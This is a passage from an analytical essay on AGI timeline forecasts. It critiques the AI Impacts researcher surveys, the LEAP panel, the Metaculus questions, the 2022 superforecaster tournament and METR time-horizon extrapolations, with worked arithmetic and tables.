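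Another possible explanation is that people thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The need for robots could then have delayed only their FAOL forecasts. AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and the answers don't fit this idea well. The most common categories were computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77, so many respondents apparently expected jobs like their own to be automated last. Healthcare, which includes plenty of physical work, came third with 56, followed by management and the arts.

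Those preliminary questions could be part of the explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. The HLMI group didn't do this. Someone who has just thought of a very hard job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the words "every task".

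There is some evidence that the HLMI group did read those words loosely. In the combined forecasts, AI was 27 years away from solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, three years later than HLMI. (AI did it within three years of the survey.) A machine could beat mathematicians at their work without solving any famous problem, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that many people took HLMI to mean something like "AI that is generally better than us" and didn't check it against the hardest tasks they could think of.

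Some of the FAOL group may also have ignored the instruction about adoption and estimated when machines will actually have taken over all jobs, which could easily be decades after the technology exists. Careful readers do make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, described FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

The order of the questions and the misreading about adoption seem the best of these explanations, but the existing data can't distinguish between them. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by having a random half of the HLMI group consider the occupations before giving their forecasts. If that half gave dates several decades later than the other half, it would suggest that the 2047 forecast came from respondents not thinking through the details. Little or no difference would make the misreading the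 more likely cause.

### One forecast from both questions

Adamczewski treats high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two versions of one question and pools the answers. There were more HLMI respondents, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both counted equally. He then took the median of all the individual probability curves at each date. This gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. For HLMI alone, the original method gave 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110.

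He wanted a single result because readers had been picking the earlier of the two dates, the one for HLMI. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace had acknowledged that leaving the FAOL answers out of her headline figure for the 2022 survey was biased.

Adamczewski also recommends reporting a range of dates instead of the year when the chance reaches 50%, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance at between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

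The range is a clear improvement, but the pooling is more questionable. He has only moderate confidence in it, and "very low" confidence in using the median instead of the mean. Pooling makes sense if the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers comes only from how the questions were worded. But if the FAOL group was partly forecasting adoption, the pooled curve mixes a technical milestone with an economic one, and 2073 is not really a forecast of either. He also weights the two groups equally, though the data don't determine the right weights, and giving more weight to the HLMI answers would make the date earlier.

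For the average-human standard, the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are more useful than those about full automation of labor (FAOL), because the FAOL question directed attention to the last job that machines could take over. A typical adult can't do most jobs, so the hardest occupation to automate has little to do with when AI will match a typical adult. But HLMI is still more demanding than the average-human standard, and the 2023 forecasts predate three years of rapid progress. Both are reasons to expect AI to meet the average-human standard well before 2047, if the researchers' views are a reasonable guide at all.

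### Other surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a survey that preceded those by AI Impacts. It was conducted in 2012 and 2013, when few people expected language models to become important. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than AI Impacts' definition and closer to the average-human standard.

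Researchers in 2012 and 2023 gave similar dates for very different achievements, which is a little suspicious. The later group may have become more optimistic by just enough to offset the harder definition. Or respondents may have a rough date in mind for "human-level AI" and give it regardless of how the survey defines the term. Their apparently loose reading of HLMI also suggests the second explanation.

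More recent surveys have asked about AGI without asking for a date. In a survey reported in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, consulted 475 members. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of these members thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

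This result concerns the method of reaching AGI more than the date, although it is sometimes cited against short timelines. A researcher could believe that bigger versions of existing models will never be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing ideas by 2030. The result is evidence against forecasts that depend on scaling alone, but its strength depends on what the members took "current approaches" to include, and developers have kept changing their training methods since.

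O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 authors of AI papers and analyzing 4,260 responses. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The reported response rate is 7.6%, but this seems to count everyone who started the questionnaire. The analyzed responses come to about 4% of the invitations.

The question about whether AGI is inevitable did not define AGI or set a deadline. Someone expecting AGI in 2027 and someone expecting it in 2300 could both have agreed, so the 51% figure is almost no evidence about the date. The 24% who disagreed are more interesting because AI Impacts' request for the year of a 90% chance gives such people no natural way to answer. That is a real weakness if as many as a quarter of researchers doubt that AGI has to happen.

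O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The large effects of wording support the first objection. The second is weaker, because a probability is a way to express uncertainty and the raw answers vary enormously. That variety is lost mainly when other people quote a single year from the combined curve.

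They also conclude that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than outsiders are. But 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and working in AI research doesn't necessarily mean working closely with the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical that AI could automate AI research and set off explosive progress.

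Company researchers may be better informed, since they see models before release, or they may be biased by their employers' hopes and their own choice of career. A sample of 25 is too small to determine which. It does show that the date a survey forecasts could depend on how many company researchers it includes, and surveys that find respondents through published papers probably include too few of the best-informed ones.

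The interviews also covered public access, which the large surveys barely address. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, the developer of the first human-level system could use it for research for some time before the public has access.

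## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts surveys people who know a lot about AI but may not be skilled forecasters, and its published forecasts can be years old. Forecasting panels and online platforms try to address both problems. A panel recruits people with proven forecasting records alongside experts and regularly sends them new questions. A platform lets anyone make a forecast and change it at any time. The most prominent panel and platform are the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and Metaculus. Recent LEAP answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, whereas Metaculus users reach 50% in April 2030.

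### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts in four groups: computer scientists who study AI, economists, AI industry staff, and policy researchers. The industry group includes technical staff at the leading AI companies, whom surveys often miss when they draw their samples from recent publications. The four groups gave similar forecasts in the first three waves, so a shortage of company staff may distort the researcher surveys less than the interviews with 25 researchers suggested.

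LEAP also includes superforecasters. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament on forecasting world events, run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public forecasting site. A third group, made up of members of the general public, answers the same questions.

By November 2025, 280 of the 4,013 potential experts on the institute's lists (7%) had completed at least one survey. Invited experts could also recommend others, which added 172 names. Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for the low participation by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and their main conclusions didn't change. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the institute knows about. It wouldn't remove the bias if people who expect AGI soon were more likely to join a panel about AI, or less likely because they were busy building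 it.

The panelists do put in more effort than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute also pays panelists according to their accuracy, under rules that reward people for reporting what they really believe. One common rule sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and answers 70% expects a penalty of

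0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she exaggerates and answers 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. Such scoring works well for questions about next year, but it can't do much for a question about AGI, since the answer may not be known for decades.

### What the panel forecast about AGI

LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to Forecasting Research, the institute first asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it happens this century.

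AGI here means a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people become more productive by using AI.

The 90% threshold lets an AI fail at a tenth of a lawyer's useful desk work and still qualify. But the system must succeed in every occupation, so a single difficult one could delay AGI by years. The same requirement is probably why researchers gave such late dates for full automation of labor.

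A footnote to the institute's post words the definition differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, with no mention of a cost limit. The longer, 90th-percentile definition reads more like a survey question, so the forecasts probably refer to it, but the post does not explain the difference. If the panelists were shown the footnote's version, their forecasts are more optimistic than they look, because they are for a harder achievement.

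The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's 2050 date for AGI assumes that agreement comes this century. The overall probability of agreement by a given year this century is the probability under that assumption multiplied by 80%, the chance that it holds.

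| By the end of | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date should be about halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057. The superforecasters' figures give a 40% chance by 2047. If their later dates are spaced like the experts', that chance reaches 50% in the mid-2050s.

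These conversions are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are each a median, and the two may come from different respondents.

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Dev | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Emil | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 47.5%. Multiplying the medians can also give too high a figure. If the panelists who answered 95%, 80% and 50% in the first column had answered 80%, 20% and 50% in the second, the median overall chance would be 25%. The institute has every panelist's answers, so it could multiply each person's answers first and then take the median. Until it does, "the 2050s" is a safer summary than 2057.

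Another question from the same wave suggests that the panel has come to expect more from AI. It uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, in spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

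On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, compared with a roughly 20% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a mean and the other comes from medians. But they suggest that some experts think that before AI meets the panel's definition of AGI, it could change society as much as agriculture did.

The survey closed almost four months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If the panel's forecasts have kept shifting in the same direction, its dates would be earlier now.

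### Forecasting what a panel will say

AGI could be on sale for years before most panelists agree that it exists, judging by the arguments over GPT-6 Astra. Agreement could also come too early, if panelists judge by their own idea of AGI rather than the official definition. The institute has committed to running LEAP for only a few years, so anyone who forecasts 2050 has to imagine what a similar panel would say by then.

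The institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, it described three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

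Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 80% or 90% likely to win.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked through the problem. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she gives a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she gives a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

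0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

This is much higher than her 23% chance of rapid progress. The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is a third quantity. If she is certain that 30% of them will choose it whatever happens, she should answer 30%, however likely she thinks rapid progress is.

In late 2025, the institute corrected its report and public summary, which now describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute also defended the format, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so it can score the forecasts and pay people for accuracy. titotal accepted that reason but wanted LEAP to also ask directly for the probability of rapid progress.

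Although the correction describes the question the institute asked, we can't tell from it which question people answered. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted he had misread what he was supposed to estimate. The 23% figure is therefore weak evidence about AGI by 2030, whichever wording accompanies it. The error does not affect the other 17 questions.

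The scenarios also drew criticism. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. *A major flaw* argued that treating this as the minimum could raise respondents' expectations. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Nobody can measure the effect without a second version of the question for comparison.

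The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the main error because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, not how large that majority will be. titotal's first point still applies, since the chance that a panel will recognize AGI differs from the chance that AGI exists. By 2100 the difference is probably small, because the panel would have had decades to decide. It matters more for the median year, which includes however long the panelists expect the argument over whether AGI exists to last.

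That year also accounts for some or all of the release delay, because the system must be commercially available, though a company could sell it only to vetted customers.

Forecasts of commercial availability depend partly on whether governments would block a sale. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

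### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. Users don't trade, so it isn't a prediction market. For a question about a date, each user enters a probability curve, and the site combines the curves. Its two best-known AGI questions each require a single system to pass four tests.

Anthony (2020) posed the easier of two questions about general AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* Seven months later, Barnett (2020) posed the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which only requires that at least some humans could pass its tests.

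| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passing as human | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Written test | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests everyday knowledge through multiple-choice questions | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of questions from many fields |
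| Technical test | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved with the first answer |
| Practical test | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

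The single-system requirement rules out a collection of specialized programs. In the harder question, the AI must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on the written test, or to identify the car parts while assembling them.

The robotics task is the largest difference between the weak and general questions. In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the general one, more than five and a half years later. Some of that gap must come from the general question's longer and harsher conversation test. But poor robotic dexterity could delay the general question's resolution even after a system has passed every other test.

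People disagree about which test is hardest even in the weak question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was hardest because it was the only one with an opponent. A trader in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead bet against success because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system.

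To pass the Turing test, a machine has to be mistaken for a human, so a system could fail because it answers too quickly or knows too much. Companies also have little commercial reason to build a system that lies about being an AI, or to give one hands to assemble a model car. The forecasting questions could therefore stay open for a while after the technology is good enough, because nobody has run the tests.

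Barnett's question allows for this to some extent, because it can resolve in any of three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes all four tests, the developer of an existing system can credibly state that it would pass, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts can decide by majority vote.

The official date is the day of the first talk, press release, paper or other public report that describes the system and what it can do. "Publicly announced" therefore does not mean that the public can use it. The announcement could come long after the system was technically ready, if the company had kept it secret, or even after public release, if customers had been using the model for months before anybody tried it on the car.

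### How the Metaculus date has moved

The median for the general question has changed direction at least once since 2022.

| Date of the forecast | Median | 25% and 75% dates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | Not given |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | Not given |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 and June 2045 |
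| December 6, 2026 | April 2030 | Not given |

In February 2025, when Metaculus had forecasts from 1,499 people on this question, the middle half of the combined probability covered about eleven and a half years. By the end of October it covered almost seventeen, so the users had become less certain as well as more pessimistic. The recent median is an exact date, April 15, 2030, but the combined probability is probably still spread over a decade or more.

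The February 2025 and December 2026 medians are only eleven days apart, so the expected wait shrank as time passed, from just over five years to less than three and a half.

The passage of time should also have pushed the median later. In February 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of an announcement by October 2026. That month has passed and the question is still open. Removing the past dates from the old forecast leaves 75 percentage points of probability, so the new median would be where the old curve reached 62.5% (25 + 37.5). That is halfway between the old median of April 2030 and the old 75% date of April 2038, or around 2034. Metaculus users now give a median of 2030, so developments since early 2025 have made their forecast about four years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

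The same adjustment accounts for perhaps about a year of the shift to 2033. The rest came either from forecasters changing their minds or from a change in who was forecasting.

The second possibility is a real one because of how Metaculus combines forecasts. Its standard method keeps each user's latest curve, gives newer curves more weight, and averages them. Suppose two old forecasts give a 20% chance by 2030 and two new ones give 60%. With equal weights the average is 40%. If each new forecast counts three times as much as an old one, the average is

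(2 × 20% + 6 × 60%) / 8 = 50%

The weighting limits the influence of people who forecast in 2020 and never came back. But it also allows the median to move when different people forecast, even if no individual has revised a forecast. It is hard to tell from the question's total of 1,900 forecasters how many have looked at it this year.

Small movements in the medians are especially hard to interpret. In the second half of October 2025, the median for the general question moved about four months earlier, while the median for the weak question moved two months later. It is difficult to think of news that would bring forward the harder milestone and delay the easier one, but a few new forecasts on each question would be enough to produce both shifts.

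The median forecast on Metaculus's weak AGI question had been moving later for longer than that. It was October 18, 2025 when the Manifold market on weak AGI opened. By September 2025 it was April 2027, with a middle range from January 2026 to May 2030, and six weeks later it was October 2027.

Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which copies the terms of the general question, showed an expected date of 2036 in April 2026. This is not directly comparable with the much earlier Metaculus forecasts, because it is an average instead of a median, and a few very late possibilities can raise an average a lot. If a trader thinks 2028, 2030 and 2050 are equally likely, her median is 2030 and her average is 2036. The market is also small and uses play money, so it adds little evidence, though its date is consistent with *Artificial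 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which in the same month placed the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s.

Metaculus is not fully independent of the other forecasts either. In December 2026 it listed the November update by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project among the main influences on the general question, as a reason to expect AGI sooner. If Metaculus users moved toward 2030 partly because of that update, the two forecasts should count as less than two pieces of evidence.

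### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT launched.

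Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the answers to two questions about AGI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The other was when a single system would pass four tests, three very similar to those in Metaculus' general question. The fourth test was to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, which didn't require a robot.

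| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Median date for passing the four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| 5% and 95% dates | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2097 |

Few people answered these questions, and few of the experts specialized in AI, so the expert figures are very rough. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts gave dates for the four tests, and nine of those experts specialized in AI. No more than 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, and five of them specialized in AI.

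In the teams' explanations, people who gave early dates extrapolated from the language and image models of the previous year or two. People who gave late dates pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had underestimated the difficulties, and many thought that bigger versions of existing models would not be enough. One team suggested deferring to well-known forecasts, including Metaculus, so these answers weren't entirely independent.

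The forecasts again depended heavily on the definition. In a follow-up survey over the next few months, the institute asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or that had transformed the world just as deeply. The median superforecaster said 13%. In the tournament, the superforecasters had given a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. Most of them evidently thought that an AI could pass these demanding tests and still be far from replacing workers.

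Forecasters with good records have disagreed about when AGI will arrive. In January 2023 Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Its definition required an AI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. That test is at least as hard as the conversation test in the tournament. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of an AI passing all four of its tests by 2035.

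Superforecasters have since come to consider AGI by about mid-century more likely. In 2022 they gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI had been achieved by 2050, and in 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP gave about a 40% chance that most of the panel would do so by 2047. The comparison is loose because the questions have different judges and probably different definitions of AGI, and many of the forecasters are different. But the change is large and consistent with the rise in superforecasters' expectations between the first and eighth waves of LEAP.

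### Why Metaculus and LEAP differ by almost three decades

Part of the gap between 2030 and the 2050s comes from differences in definition. LEAP's definition requires a product that beats strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost, and a majority to agree that it does. Metaculus requires four demonstrations and an announcement. A forecaster could easily expect the demonstrations many years before the product, as the 2022 superforecasters did.

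The timing of the forecasts explains a little more of the gap. The LEAP answers are seven months older than the latest Metaculus median, and expectations were moving earlier that year. Metaculus forecasts moved about three years earlier between October 2025 and December 2026, so even a similar shift on LEAP would leave most of the gap.

The remaining explanation is that different kinds of people are forecasting, and the 2022 data suggest that this matters a great deal. In October 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that could pass their four tests. Metaculus users gave 2040 for a very similar list that also included the robotics task. The difference in definitions should have made the superforecasters' date earlier, because assembling a model car is surely harder for an AI than learning a video game, but their date was twenty years later.

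It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who are excited about AI probably choose AGI questions more often. The Forecasting Research Institute selected its superforecasters for accuracy, but on world events over fairly short periods. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did no better than the experts on 38 near-term questions. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that they had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than the experts had. Those errors are a reason to move LEAP's dates somewhat earlier, but they are too short-term to show how far to move a forecast for the 2050s.

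Both dates are probably too late for the average-human standard. LEAP's threshold is far above a typical adult's abilities, so AI could match a typical adult long before reaching it. The Metaculus question is closer to the right level, but it includes a robotics task that doesn't test mental work. Anyone who accepts its median of April 2030 should expect a system to pass the other three tests by then, and quite possibly sooner.

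## Forecasts extrapolated from measured trends

A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a milestone by choosing a measure that has been improving steadily, deciding what value would amount to the milestone, and calculating when the trend will reach that value. Surveys and panels instead collect opinions about the date. Using trend extrapolation, Lifland and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which trend to use and how far it has to go.

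### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

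METR fits a curve to the results. The AI's chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.6. By this curve, the model had a 74% chance on a two-hour task and still had a 33% chance on one that takes a person 40 hours.

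The horizon is measured by how long people take to do a task, not how long the AI takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks as a group, but the rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

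The growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks matters too. With METR's previous set of tasks and a slightly different set of models, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for METR on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

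Measurements of long horizons have been very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR had few long tasks at the time, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is *H* today, doubles every *D* months and has to reach *R*, the wait in months is

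D × log₂(R/H)

Suppose an AI needs a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, to reach some milestone, and the horizon was 40 hours on November 20, 2026. The horizon then has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months, so with these inputs the trend reaches the milestone in July 2028.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 3.6 months | Every 196 days |
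|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | April 2028 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | August 2028 | January 2029 | October 2030 |

These dates cover almost three and a half years, though they all start from the same measurement.

Errors in that measurement matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift the forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% has a bigger effect, adding 3.3 doublings, or a year, if the 80% horizon is still about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

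Nobody knows what horizon to require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

A constant doubling time is also an assumption. Growth could speed up if very long projects require few skills beyond those needed for long ones, because an AI that could manage a six-month project could then manage a two-year one. It could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable part of developers' spending on computing. The horizon was then growing about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives the same rate, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

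Equal multiples of task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend line that starts in 2023 is probably a bit too steep. This should matter less for growth from 40 hours upward, if the pattern Fithian found outside the easy range also holds for very long tasks.

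### Well-specified tasks and real work

METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and results that software can grade, while most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that software can't grade. The human times for these tasks come from people new to a project, who are slower than employees who know it well. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

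The time horizon is especially awkward to use for the average-human standard. A typical adult couldn't do most of these tasks in any amount of time, so AI passed the average human at this kind of work long ago. Long tasks require an AI to keep track of what it has done, but success at them is weak evidence that it would remember a conversation from last week.

METR's November update also included work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

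AI companies have begun to publish data on how AI performs in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures AI agents' performance in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finish, without human help, 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a bit under three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Performance also varies widely by type of task. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

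Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Starting from a horizon 33 times shorter would add five doublings to the calculation above, or about 18 months to each date in the 3.6-month column. Naam would add more, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October much more slowly than the trend.

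Naam's multiples may be too high. Some tasks inside a company may be impossible as stated, and if a fifth of them were, even a perfect AI could complete at most 80% of them. He also inferred the METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds a source of error. But the comparison at 50% success also suggests that AI does worse on messier work than on METR's tasks, so a date based only on those tasks is probably too early for messier work.

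### The AI Futures Model

A simple trend line does not account for the possibility that AI will help build better AI. The three-stage AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, is designed to include this effect.

1. Automated coding. AI takes over more and more programming until it becomes an Automated Coder (AC). At this point the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
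2. Research judgment. AI gets better at deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, until it qualifies as an SAR.
3. Feedback on research speed. Better AI researchers build still better ones. New ideas also get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI's research ability grows fast enough to make up for that.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. For the first stage, the forecasters originally chose the time horizon that an AC would need, then worked out how much effective compute that would take. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have repeatedly moved their median dates for an AC earlier.

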